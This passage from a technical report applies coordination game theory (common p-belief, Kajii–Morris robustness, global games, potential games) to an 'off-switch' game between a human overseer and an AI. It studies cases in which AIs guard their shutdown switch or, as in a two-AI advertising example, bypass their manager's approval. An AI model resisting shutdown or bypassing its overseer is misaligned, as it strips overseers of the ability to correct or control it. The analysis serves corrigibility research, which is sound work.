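where *C*ʳ*F* is the event that *F* is common *r*-belief. With P(*F*) = 0.99 and *r* = 0.4, the bound is 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.97. This holds for any information the two sides might have, including any exchange of messages.

The multiplier of 3 comes from adding up how far a doubt can spread. *F* fails 1% of the time. A player that gives *F* a probability below 40% must have seen something at least 1.5 times as likely to come with a failure of *F* as without one. Cases in which *F* holds but a player doubts it can therefore add at most two-thirds of 1%. Doubts about those doubts can add at most two-thirds of that, and so on. In the worst case the total is 1% × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …), or 3%. The multiplier grows quickly as *r* approaches one half:

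| *r* | Multiplier | Lowest possible P(*C*ʳ*F*) when P(*F*) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 98.3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 94.5% |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 or more | None | 0% |

When *p* is one half or more, each round of doubt can be as large as the one before, so a doubt of any size can spread to every case. This happens in the email game. Kajii and Morris (1997) discuss another example in *Common p-Belief*. Two people read a position on a circular scale. If their readings are always identical, any fact about the position is common *p*-belief whenever it is true. But if the readings differ by tiny random amounts, no fact that rules out a stretch of the scale is common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half.

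The bound is weaker for a fact that neither side can check for itself. With the same numbers, it falls from 97% to 90%.

### Robustness and unequal stakes

Kajii and Morris used this bound to define and test robustness. An equilibrium is robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. A nearby game has the same players and actions, and almost certainly the payoffs are the original ones and each player knows its own. In the remaining cases, the payoffs can be anything. For example, the AI might gain by guarding, whatever the overseer does. The players' information can take any form as long as they share a prior, so a robust equilibrium also survives the endless email exchange if the risk of conflict and the loss rate are both low enough.

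The players' thresholds need not be equal. Let the AI gain *M*ᴬ from cooperating together and lose *L*ᴬ from cooperating alone, and let *M*ᴼ and *L*ᴼ be the overseer's gain and loss. Their thresholds are

*p*ᴬ = *L*ᴬ/(*M*ᴬ + *L*ᴬ) and *p*ᴼ = *L*ᴼ/(*M*ᴼ + *L*ᴼ)

Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium is robust if its thresholds sum to less than 1. Multiplying out *p*ᴬ + *p*ᴼ < 1 and cancelling gives

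*L*ᴬ · *L*ᴼ < *M*ᴬ · *M*ᴼ

Cooperation in the two-sided shutdown game is therefore robust when the product of the losses is below the product of the gains. If the product of the losses is larger, mutual refusal is the only robust equilibrium. This condition is derived for the shutdown game, but it matches Harsanyi and Selten's standard criterion of risk dominance, which identifies the robust equilibrium in games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria.

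An overseer who has much to lose can thus still trust an AI, provided that the AI has little to lose by deferring. Suppose she gains 10 from successful cooperation and loses 100 if she trusts an AI that guards. Her threshold is 100/110, or about 91%. If the AI gains 5, the product of the gains is 50, and the result depends on what the AI loses by deferring to an overseer who restricts it:

| AI's loss | AI's threshold | Sum of thresholds | Product of losses | Is cooperation robust? | Multiplier |
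|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 1.076 | 100 | No | None |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 0.983 | 40 | Yes | 55 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.929 | 10 | Yes | 14 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.909 | 0 | Yes | 11 |

The multiplier is (1 − min(*p*ᴬ, *p*ᴼ))/(1 − *p*ᴬ − *p*ᴼ), Kajii and Morris's general version of the factor in the bound. At a loss of 0.4, cooperation is robust by definition, but a 1% chance of abnormal payoffs could still prevent cooperation in up to 55% of cases. To keep that figure below 5%, the chance of abnormal payoffs would have to be under 0.1%. A designer should therefore aim to satisfy the product condition by a wide margin. The multiplier is 11 even when the AI loses nothing by deferring, because the overseer's own threshold is so high.

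Robustness is still survival in the weak sense, since it guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists nearby. If the rare abnormal AIs always guard, mutual refusal remains an equilibrium too. Failing the test means that some small disturbance would rule out cooperation, but an overseer may not face that disturbance. Kajii and Morris showed that every strict equilibrium would pass if the test covered only games with a bounded number of states, or games in which the players' signals are independent. This is another reason to limit the length of a confirmation protocol.

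The common prior matters more here than in Monderer and Samet's theorem. Kajii and Morris describe two players with different priors, each of whom is almost sure that the other has seen slightly worse news. Both players can give an event a probability of 99% even though it is not common *p*-belief for any *p* above 5%. An overseer and an AI that interpret the same evidence differently could be in this position, and low thresholds would then not protect them.

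Kajii and Morris define robustness for equilibria of games whose payoffs start out as common knowledge. Most models of shutdown already include private information, and *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends the definition to such games.

### More than one AI

With several parties, each one's threshold is the confidence it needs that all the others will cooperate. The thresholds must still sum to less than 1, which becomes harder as the group grows. If *n* parties each gain *M* when everyone cooperates, and anyone who cooperates without the full group loses *L*, cooperation is robust only if *L* is below *M*/(*n* − 1). For an overseer and nine AIs with equal stakes, each party's loss must be less than a ninth of its gain. The overseer who stands to gain 10 or lose 100 could work with one AI whose loss is below 0.5. With five such AIs, each one's loss would have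 to be below about 0.09. These figures are derived from Kajii and Morris's conditions.

With three players, even a game's only equilibrium may not be robust. In an example by Kajii and Morris, each player can take a safe payoff of 1/4 or choose heads or tails, hoping to differ from one particular neighbour. A player who chooses a side gets 1 for differing, loses 1 for matching, and gets 0 if the neighbour plays safe. In the only equilibrium, everybody plays safe. But if there is a small chance that certain players are bound to choose a side, a neighbour who thinks this likely enough chooses the opposite side. That gives the next player a reason to choose a side too, and with suitable information nobody ever plays safe. A proof that joint deferral is the only equilibrium among three or more AIs therefore doesn't show that it would survive small doubts.

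In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study whether AIs that would each defer to a human when alone still defer when they act together. Each AI can act, wait for the human's approval or switch itself off. The human knows the true payoffs and follows a fixed, slightly noisy rule, so only the AIs have to predict each other. All receive the same payoff, but they may disagree about what it will be, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that these disagreements are common knowledge.

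If a single AI's belief about the value of its plan is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is provably optimal exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where β measures how erratic the human is. If σ and β are both 1, the AI waits when μ is within 0.5 of zero.

In their example, two AIs each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each thinks that its own campaign would earn 0.48 on average and that the other's would lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the payoff is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Either AI would wait for approval if the other had scrapped its campaign. Scrapping is always worse than waiting, which leaves these expected payoffs, with AI 1's first:

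| | AI 2 launches | AI 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| AI 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

AI 1 does better by launching, no matter what AI 2 does, and AI 2's best reply is to launch too. An AI that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting AI expects to lose money. Both AIs therefore bypass her, although either one alone would have accepted her decision.

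This failure requires very little common knowledge. AI 1 only has to be confident that AI 2 won't scrap its campaign. With these rounded payoffs, AI 2 launches if it assigns a probability above one in eight to AI 1 launching. Even if AI 2 might scrap its campaign, AI 1 needs to assign a probability of only about one in nine to AI 2 launching. The thresholds sum to about 0.24, so by Kajii and Morris's theorem the bad outcome is robust, and weakening the assumption of common knowledge would not restore deferral.

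If the value of both plans together is the sum of their separate values, however, an AI that would wait on its own does best to wait whatever the others do. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for any number of AIs. Such an AI has a threshold of 0 and needs no beliefs about the others, so deferral does not require the assumption that the AIs' beliefs are common knowledge.

Small departures from this additive case can change whether an AI defers. An AI that estimates its plan's value at 0.4 waits when it is alone. If running both plans adds 0.15, its plan is worth 0.55 when the other AI acts, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without asking. More generally, an AI waits while another acts exactly when the extra value of its own plan, given the other's, meets the single-AI condition for waiting. An overseer of several AIs could therefore make deferral more reliable by assigning them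 tasks whose values depend little on one another.

### Why agreement is easier than coordination

The two advertising AIs openly disagree about what each campaign is worth, so by Aumann's agreement theorem they cannot share a prior.

The theorem has an approximate version, which limits how far two people with a common prior can disagree. Monderer and Samet first proved one for common *p*-belief, and Morris's version needs only weak common *p*-belief. If it is weak common *p*-belief that the AI's estimate of some probability is *q*ᴬ and the overseer's is *q*ᴼ, then

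|*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴼ| ≤ 2(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, for example, their estimates of the AI's reliability can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The proof compares averages over two events. Weak common *p*-belief means that the AI can recognise an event over which its estimate averages *q*ᴬ, and the overseer can recognise an event over which her estimate averages *q*ᴼ. Each event has a probability of at least *p* given the other. Both averages therefore lie within 1 − *p* of the average over the cases where both events happen, and so within 2(1 − *p*) of each other.

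Coordination needs more because a player acts on everything it has seen, so high confidence on average is not enough. In the email game, an AI that has received no confirmation guards, even if it would have deferred on average, and this starts the unravelling. When the two sides only compare estimates, ignoring some information cannot weaken either estimate by much, but a player deciding whether to risk a loss has no reason to ignore what it knows.

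The email game shows how large the gap between weak common *p*-belief and common *p*-belief can be. Before any messages go out, both sides give compatible aims a probability of 95%, so compatibility is weak common 0.95-belief in every outcome, but it is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.497. Once the evidence has arrived, both sides are certain that their aims are compatible, yet they still don't cooperate if the loss is larger than the gain.

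This limits what agreement can do for corrigibility. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), *N* people and AIs exchange messages about *M* objectives until, with high probability, every pair's estimates for each objective are within ε of each other. The ε is a tolerance, not a loss rate. The participants need not start from a common prior. They exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with one, adopt it, and continue until their estimates are close enough.

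Nayebi proved that any such procedure requires, in the worst case, exchanging a number of bits at least proportional to *MN*² log(1/ε), even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of participants therefore quadruples this minimum. Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a short list of values for AI systems, because encoding all human values would be intractable.

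This analysis drops the common prior but keeps a lot of common knowledge. Everyone's information partition is common knowledge throughout, so every participant can work out what a message reveals about its sender. An overseer and an AI that completed the procedure would hold similar estimates of each objective's value. That would help in the original off-switch game, where first-order beliefs are enough. In the two-sided game, each would still need to be confident that the other will cooperate.

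The blog post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* presents corrigibility as a safer target within the difficult problem that these lower bounds describe. Nayebi ranks deference above the task, which gives the AI a confidence threshold of 0. The overseer still needs enough confidence that the AI has those priorities. If she gains 10 when it does and loses 100 when it doesn't, she needs to be about 91% sure.

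## Noisy private estimates of the AI's reliability: global games

Common *p*-belief measures how much confidence an overseer and an AI share. Much of that confidence comes from measurement. The overseer runs evaluations and inspects the shutdown mechanism, while the AI has its own evidence about the switch and about how its aims compare with hers. Their estimates may be very close but will rarely be identical. In a global game, each player sees the payoff-relevant state with a little private noise. Carlsson and van Damme proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that in games with two players and two actions, vanishing noise can leave a single prediction where the same game without noise has two equilibria.

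### Two equilibria when both sides know the state

Let θ measure how well deferral and trust pay. It is high if the switch is reliable and the AI's aims are close to the overseer's, and negative if cooperation would do harm even when both sides take part. A side that cooperates alone pays a cost *c*:

| | Trust | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | θ, θ | θ − *c*, 0 |
| Guard | 0, θ − *c* | 0, 0 |

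*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents an investment game with these payoffs for *c* = 1. The application to shutdown is this report's own derivation. In the earlier notation, the gain *M* is θ and the loss *L* is *c* − θ, so the first shutdown game, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, has θ = 1 and *c* = 3.

If θ is common knowledge, each side does better to refuse when θ is below 0 and to cooperate when θ is above *c*, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and *c*, mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are both equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the two sides will reach.

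### How elimination reaches a single cutoff

Now suppose that neither side sees θ. Each sees an estimate *x*, which is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before measuring, neither side considers any value of θ more likely than another. A side with estimate *x* then expects θ to be *x* on average, and thinks the other side's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. If it expects the other side to cooperate only above some estimate *k*, cooperating is worth

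*x* − *c* · Φ((*k* − *x*)/(√2 · σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The second term is the cost of cooperating alone times the probability that the other side refuses.

The argument removes actions that could not be a best reply, starting from both ends of the scale.

1. A side with an estimate below 0 refuses, and a side with an estimate above *c* cooperates, whatever it expects of the other.
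2. An AI with an estimate just above 0 gives about a 50% probability to the overseer's estimate being below 0, in which case she restricts. Deferring is therefore worth at most about −*c*/2, so the AI guards. An overseer with the same estimate restricts for the same reason.
3. A side with an estimate just below *c* gives about a 50% probability to the other's estimate being above *c*, in which case the other cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worth at least about *c*/2, so this side cooperates.
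4. Both regions have now grown, and the same reasoning applies at their new edges. It stops only at an estimate where a side is indifferent if the other switches at exactly the same estimate. The other then refuses with probability one half, so *x* − *c*/2 = 0.

The two regions meet at *c*/2. With *c* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first rounds of elimination go as follows:

| Round | Both sides refuse below | Both sides cooperate above |
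|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 7 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) states the general rule for symmetric games of this kind. The cutoff is the estimate at which a player is indifferent between its two actions if it thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. This means both sides take the risk-dominant action.

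Suppose *c* = 1 and θ = 0.4. Both sides would gain 0.4 by cooperating. If σ is 0.01, an estimate would have to be off by ten standard deviations to reach 0.5, so the AI guards and the overseer restricts practically every time. They do so even though they know a lot about θ. By Morris and Shin's formula, if σ is 0.006 and both estimates are 0.4, each side is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are this sure, and so on through ten levels. They could rationally cooperate if it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2. But with this kind of noise, no lower bound on θ is common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half, and cooperation at θ = 0.4 requires a *p* of at least 0.6.

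The cutoff is 0.5 for every σ above zero, so more accurate instruments do not recover the lost cooperation. They do make it less common for one side to cooperate alone, except very near the cutoff. At θ = 0.5, each side cooperates half the time, independently of the other. The AI therefore defers to an overseer who restricts it in a quarter of cases, and the overseer trusts an AI that is guarding in another quarter.

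Ruling out cooperation at an estimate of 0.4 takes seven rounds of iterated elimination when σ is 0.1 and more than 40 when σ is 0.01, which is a lot to expect of a person. Morris and Shin point out that a player can reach the same result more simply by estimating θ, assuming the other side is equally likely to choose either action, and taking the action with the higher expected payoff. An overseer who has never heard of iterated elimination could behave this way out of ordinary caution.

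Cooperation fails in the global game under nearly the same condition as in the email game, since θ is below *c*/2 exactly when *L* is above *M*. When θ is above *c*/2, mutual refusal remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation in the email game, but cooperation is the only prediction in the global game, so the guarantee holds in the strong sense.

### When the costs are unequal

Let cooperating alone cost the AI *c*ᴬ and the overseer *c*ᴼ. At the cutoff θ\*, the AI is indifferent if it gives probability θ\*/*c*ᴬ to her restricting, and she is indifferent if she gives probability θ\*/*c*ᴼ to its guarding. With small noise, these two probabilities must add up to 1, because whatever makes the AI think her estimate is probably below her cutoff makes her think that the AI's is probably above its own. Solving for θ\* gives

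θ\* = *c*ᴬ*c*ᴼ/(*c*ᴬ + *c*ᴼ)

This cutoff restates the earlier product condition and is always below the smaller of the two costs. If both costs are 1, the cutoff is 0.5. If the AI's cost falls to 0.1, the cutoff falls to about 0.09 for both sides, and it stays below 0.1 even if the overseer's cost is 100. At θ = 0.4, lowering the AI's cost from 1 to 0.1 is therefore enough to restore cooperation.

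### Are the dominance regions plausible?

The elimination starts in the dominance regions, the ranges of θ in which one action is best whatever the other side does. An actual AI and overseer may never be in either region, but the possibility affects what they do at every estimate between the two regions, however small the noise.

The lower region is plausible because an overseer would restrict an AI that failed badly enough in testing, whatever she expected it to do. An AI whose aims conflict sharply with hers may also prefer to guard even if she trusts it.

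The upper region is more doubtful. It requires the overseer to trust an AI even when she is sure it is guarding against her switch. She might do that with a program that sorts photographs, but is unlikely to with one that runs a power grid. It also requires the AI to defer to the overseer even when she is sure to restrict it. Designers have some control over whether the AI defers, because its upper region begins at *c*ᴬ. Under Nayebi's ranking of goals, that region covers every state.

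The argument works even if only one side has an upper region. Suppose the overseer has no upper region, but an AI with an estimate above *c*ᴬ always defers. An overseer whose estimate is well above *c*ᴬ can expect the AI to defer, so she trusts it. An AI with an estimate a little below *c*ᴬ can then expect her to trust it, and the elimination continues downwards as before.

If neither side has an upper region, elimination from below still rules out cooperation up to the cutoff, but above the cutoff mutual refusal is an equilibrium again, as in the email game. The lower region alone therefore rules out cooperation at θ = 0.4, and the upper region alone guarantees it at θ = 0.6.

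The estimates must also be able to vary in small steps between the regions. If a switch either works perfectly or fails completely, and both sides can tell which without error, an AI with a working switch has no reason to worry about an overseer who thinks the switch is slightly less reliable. Reliability measured as a success rate over many trials fits the model better.

### Publishing a test result

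The overseer and the AI may also share evidence, such as a published evaluation. Suppose it leaves both sides with the belief that θ is normally distributed with mean *y* and standard deviation τ. Each then combines the published figure with its private estimate and expects θ to be (σ²*y* + τ²*x*)/(σ² + τ²). Morris and Shin worked out the case *c* = 1. A cutoff κ for this combined estimate is an equilibrium if

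κ = Φ(√γ · (κ − *y*)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

There is a single equilibrium for every possible *y* exactly when γ is at most 2π. If private estimates are much more accurate than the published one, this means that σ can be at most about 3.5τ². The private estimates therefore have to improve much faster than the published one:

| Standard error of the published result (τ) | Largest private error (σ) that guarantees one equilibrium |
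|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.03 | 0.0032 |
| 0.01 | 0.00035 |

When the private estimates are less accurate than this, the number of equilibria depends on the published figure, *y*. If σ and τ are both 0.1, the formula gives several equilibria when *y* is between about 0.25 and 0.75. At *y* = 0.7, for example, the two sides may cooperate whenever their combined estimate is above roughly 0, or only when it exceeds 0.99. If *y* is above 0.75, only the cooperative equilibrium remains, and if it is below 0.25, only the one in which they nearly always refuse. As the published figure becomes more accurate, the range with several equilibria widens towards the whole interval from 0 to 1.

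Publication can therefore either help or hurt cooperation in the middle of the scale. At θ = 0.4, it can make cooperation possible where failure was certain. At θ = 0.6, cooperation was assured, but after publication both sides may refuse simply because each expects the other to. They might learn which equilibrium to expect from a published specification of the AI's behavior, but only if the overseer believes that the AI follows it and the AI believes that she believes this.

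Shared evidence affects behaviour even when it leaves only one equilibrium. Suppose a published result of 1/3 has a standard error of 0.01, while private estimates are 50 times as accurate. Each side then practically ignores the published figure when it estimates θ, yet the cutoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.7. A side whose estimate is above the published figure has a slight reason to think that its own error was upward, and so that the other's estimate is lower. (Morris and Shin give the cutoff of 0.7 for private estimates 100 times as accurate, but their formula gives 0.57 in that case.)

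Small changes in public news can have large effects too. With τ = 0.1, σ = 0.03 and a published result of 0.5, a drop of 0.01 in that result raises the private estimate each side needs by about 0.07. If the drop mattered only as evidence about θ, the increase would be about 0.001. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, draw a related lesson for financial regulators, that fragility depends on the structure of information and beliefs as well as on weak fundamentals.

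### Telling each other the estimates

The two sides might try to avoid the problem by reporting their private estimates. Morris and Shin examine this by adding a payoff δ that each side receives whenever the other cooperates, regardless of its own choice. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both report truthfully and cooperate whenever that is efficient. If δ is positive, a side that plans to refuse still wants the other to cooperate, so it has a reason to exaggerate. No truthful equilibrium then achieves the efficient outcome.

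The positive case seems closer to the shutdown problem. An AI that guards its off switch would usually still want the overseer to trust it, and an overseer who restricts the AI would still want it to leave the switch alone. So neither side's assurance that θ is high is much evidence by itself. An overseer would do better with evidence she can check.

*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Kuhle and Grafenhofer, 2019) gives players private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. Several equilibria return if the information about actions is precise, but there is only one if it is poor. An AI that can see fairly well whether its overseer is preparing to restrict it may therefore have no single cutoff. When players share noisy estimates, as in *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015), a simple cutoff on each player's belief about θ is no longer an equilibrium,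 although a generalised form of cutoff strategy may be.

### What the noise does to beliefs

Many economists object to taking the noise literally. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists three objections. First, interaction often produces public information, such as market prices, which can restore multiple equilibria. Second, real private information may not consist of noisy signals, in which case there are no precisions to compare. Third, the model replaces common knowledge of the payoffs with common knowledge of the information structure, which is no more realistic. The third objection matters most for corrigibility, since an overseer and an AI are each unlikely to know exactly how the other's measurements err.

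Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, restated the global games result without signals. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter, here its estimate of θ, being higher than the other player's. They proved that each player has a unique rationalizable action if there is approximate common certainty of the rank beliefs. If each player also thinks its own estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than the other's, that action is risk-dominant.

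The connection to the cutoff is short. Let *R*(*x*) be the rank belief of a side with estimate *x*. If both sides switch at the same estimate *x*\*, a side with exactly that estimate expects the other to refuse with probability *R*(*x*\*), so it is indifferent when

*x*\* = *c* · *R*(*x*\*)

If *R* is one half everywhere, the only solution is *c*/2. With public information, *R* rises with *x*, because a side whose estimate is far above the published figure thinks the other side's is probably lower. If *R* rises steeply enough, the equation has several solutions.

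The condition can hold even if the AI knows its own aims far better than the overseer does, because each may still be unable to guess whose estimate is higher. A condition that allows *R* to vary also works. Morris and Shin show in an example that the outcome is unique, except possibly at one value of θ, if players with higher estimates are less inclined to think they rank high. They compare this to a student who takes a good mark as a sign that the test was easy and that the others did even better. An AI that scores well on an unfamiliar safety evaluation could reason the same way.

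The two sides also don't need a common prior. Suppose the AI's estimate is always about 0.2 above the overseer's, both know this, and each trusts its own figure. With *c* = 1 and small errors, the cutoffs become 0.6 for the AI and 0.4 for the overseer, so they still switch at about the same point. This derivation requires both sides to know the size of the disagreement. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extended the rank-belief condition to very large populations in a framework that doesn't assume a common prior.

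Doubt about the quality of their information can make players cooperate less. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) models players who consider several information structures and plan for the worst one. When refusing is the safe action, this doubt raises the highest equilibrium cutoff.

### Sudden bad news

Private noise rarely vanishes in practice, and when it doesn't, rank beliefs need not be close to one half. *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019) shows that they can still approach one half after a large shock. The model assumes that changes affecting everyone are occasionally very large, while individual deviations rarely are. A player who sees a huge drop therefore attributes it to a common cause and cannot tell whether its own estimate is higher or lower than the others'. Its rank belief returns to about one half, and it takes the risk-dominant action.

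In the shutdown game with *c* = 1, suppose an incident cuts both sides' estimates from 0.9 to 0.4. If the estimates had been near 0.4 all along, the two sides might have kept cooperating because each was used to the other's cooperation. After a large enough shock, refusal is the only rationalizable choice, even though both would still benefit from cooperating. A large improvement that takes θ above 0.5 makes cooperation the only rationalizable choice.

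### More players and more actions

Morris and Shin report that in games with two players and two actions each, such as one overseer and one AI, the outcome as the noise vanishes is the same for every noise distribution, under mild technical conditions and even if the players' payoffs differ. But the noise must vanish relative to the shared information. Yildiz shows in the lecture slides *Global Games* that if public and private errors shrink together at suitable rates, the cutoff can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the public mean. The prediction of *c*/2 therefore depends on the assumption that private evidence dominates.

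With more players, the cutoff depends more on the payoffs. If the cost of cooperating is proportional to the share of others who refuse, the cutoff is still *c*/2 for any number of players. If a single refusal imposes the whole cost, Morris and Shin's rule of treating every possible number of other cooperators as equally likely gives a cutoff of *c*(*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* parties, or 0.9*c* for an overseer and nine AIs. Both results assume that everyone has the same payoffs. In a currency-crisis model with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whose information is better, and the same may be true of an overseer with a fleet of AIs.

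Real overseers and AIs also have more than two actions. An overseer can tighten permissions without shutting anything down, and an AI can leave some controls alone while evading others. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, proved that coordination games with more than two actions per player do not always have a unique limit. Uniqueness can fail when players take turns improving their own payoffs and end up where they started. According to Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, such cycles need at least three actions per player. They cannot occur if each player's payoff is the product of a number that depends on its own action and a number that depends on the other player's action. A designer using a three-level scale of trust and deference would have to check whether the payoffs meet this condition.

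A model with no private estimates gives some support to the risk-dominant prediction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses agents that learn independently and occasionally make mistakes in a coordination game with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3. As the mistakes become rarer, the agents almost always end up (with probability 0.99995) in the equilibrium worth 3, which is risk-dominant. More training time or larger networks would not change this. The result is for one learning rule, but it suggests that training an AI and an overseer's policy together would not automatically find the better equilibrium.

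### When cooperation by one side does not encourage the other

The elimination also assumes that the two choices are complements, meaning that each side has more reason to cooperate when the other does. Any game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria has this property. It can fail in larger groups. Morris and Shin show that if it fails at the cutoff, the cutoff strategy is not an equilibrium under some noise distribution, though it may still be one if the property fails only far from the cutoff.

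The assumption is plausible if the AI guards because it fears the overseer will shut it down needlessly, since her trust removes that reason to guard. It is wrong if the AI guards when it expects to get away with it. Guarding is then more attractive to the AI when she trusts it than when she restricts it, but she still prefers to trust only an AI that defers. This game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so there are no two equilibria that the noise could select between. An overseer who trusted such an AI whenever her estimate exceeded the cutoff *c*/2 would give it its best opportunity to guard.

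## Shared payoffs: when the cooperative outcome survives small errors

In the email game, cooperation unravels because a side that cooperates alone bears the whole loss. Rubinstein noted that the result changes if both sides lose *L* whenever only one of them cooperates. Cooperation after a single message is then an equilibrium for any message-loss rate ε below *M*/(*M* + *L*).

### When both sides bear the loss

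In the shutdown version, the payoffs for compatible aims become:

| State *b* | Trust | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | *M*, *M* | −*L*, −*L* |
| Guard | −*L*, −*L* | 0, 0 |

The payoffs for conflicting aims stay as they were. Suppose the AI defers whenever the aims are compatible, and the overseer trusts it once the evidence arrives. The doubtful case is an AI that has sent its evidence and received no confirmation. The evidence got lost with probability *z* = 1/(2 − ε), so the AI's two options are worth:

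- Defer: (1 − *z*)*M* − *zL*
- Guard: −(1 − *z*)*L*

With private losses, guarding was worth 0 to the AI. With shared payoffs, an AI that guards while the overseer trusts it also bears her loss. Since (1 − *z*)/*z* = 1 − ε, deferring is at least as good as guarding when ε ≤ *M*/(*M* + *L*).

With *M* = 2 and *L* = 3, cooperation survives as long as the channel loses at most 40% of messages. If it loses 1%, an AI without a confirmation still expects to lose about 0.51 by deferring, as it did before, but it would lose about 1.49 by guarding. An overseer who has the evidence can count on the AI to defer, so she trusts it. One who has heard nothing restricts, because she puts the probability of conflict at 84%. (If conflict were much rarer, she would trust even without the evidence, and the two would still cooperate.)

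Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to refuse loses 3 by cooperating and nothing by refusing. The guarantee therefore holds only in the weak sense.

The AI needs to bear only part of the overseer's loss. If it loses a fraction *s* of what she loses when she trusts an AI that guards, it defers without a confirmation when *L* ≤ (1 − ε)(*M* + *sL*). In the running example, *s* needs to be only slightly more than one third, even if the overseer bears none of the AI's losses.

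### Potentials

The email game is only one way for information to go wrong. A more general argument uses a potential, which is a single function of everyone's actions whose changes match each player's own gain or loss when that player alone changes its action. In symbols, *G* is a potential if, for every player *i*,

*g*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *g*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ) = *G*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ)

where *g*ᵢ is the player's payoff, *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ′ are two of its actions, and *a*₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions. When all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is itself a potential. Some games with private losses have one too, including the two-sided shutdown game. With *M* = 2 and *L* = 3, the potentials are:

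| Outcome | Private losses | Shared losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | *M* − *L* = −1 | *M* = 2 |
| One cooperates alone | −*L* = −3 | −*L* = −3 |
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |

An outcome with the highest potential is always a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating would raise the potential further. Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proved that if a single outcome has the highest potential, it is robust in nearly Kajii and Morris's sense. The difference is that any player with abnormal payoffs must have an action that is best whatever the others do, like a rare AI that always guards. If some player is abnormal with probability η, there is an equilibrium that produces the best outcome with probability at least

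1 − η · (*G*₁ − *G*₀)/(*G*₁ − *G*₂)

where *G*₁ is the highest potential, *G*₂ the next highest and *G*₀ the lowest.

The proof fixes the abnormal players at their best actions and chooses everyone else's strategies to maximize the expected potential. This is an equilibrium because a normal player could gain only by raising the expected potential, which is already at its maximum. If the normal players all aimed for the best outcome, the expected potential would be at least (1 − η)*G*₁ + η*G*₀. If the equilibrium produces that outcome with probability π, its expected potential is at most π*G*₁ + (1 − π)*G*₂. The equilibrium does at least as well as aiming for the best outcome, so π*G*₁ + (1 − π)*G*₂ ≥ (1 − η)*G*₁ + η*G*₀, which rearranges to the bound.

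With shared losses, the multiplier on η is 1 + *L*/*M*, or 2.5 in the example. If the chance of abnormal payoffs is 1%, there is still an equilibrium where both sides cooperate at least 97.5% of the time, whatever information they have, provided they share a prior. Cooperation has the highest potential however large the loss is, but a larger loss weakens the bound. For example, the multiplier is 11 when the gain is 10 and the loss is 100.

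With private losses, mutual refusal is the robust outcome whenever *L* exceeds *M*, but partial sharing can reverse this. If each side bears a fraction *s* of the other's loss, cooperation has the highest potential when *M* + *sL* > *L*, or when *s* is above one third in the example. If only the AI shares the overseer's loss, Kajii and Morris's product condition requires *s* to exceed five sixths. One third was enough in the email game, but the threshold is much higher here because robustness covers every information structure with a common prior. These applications to shutdown are this report's own derivations.

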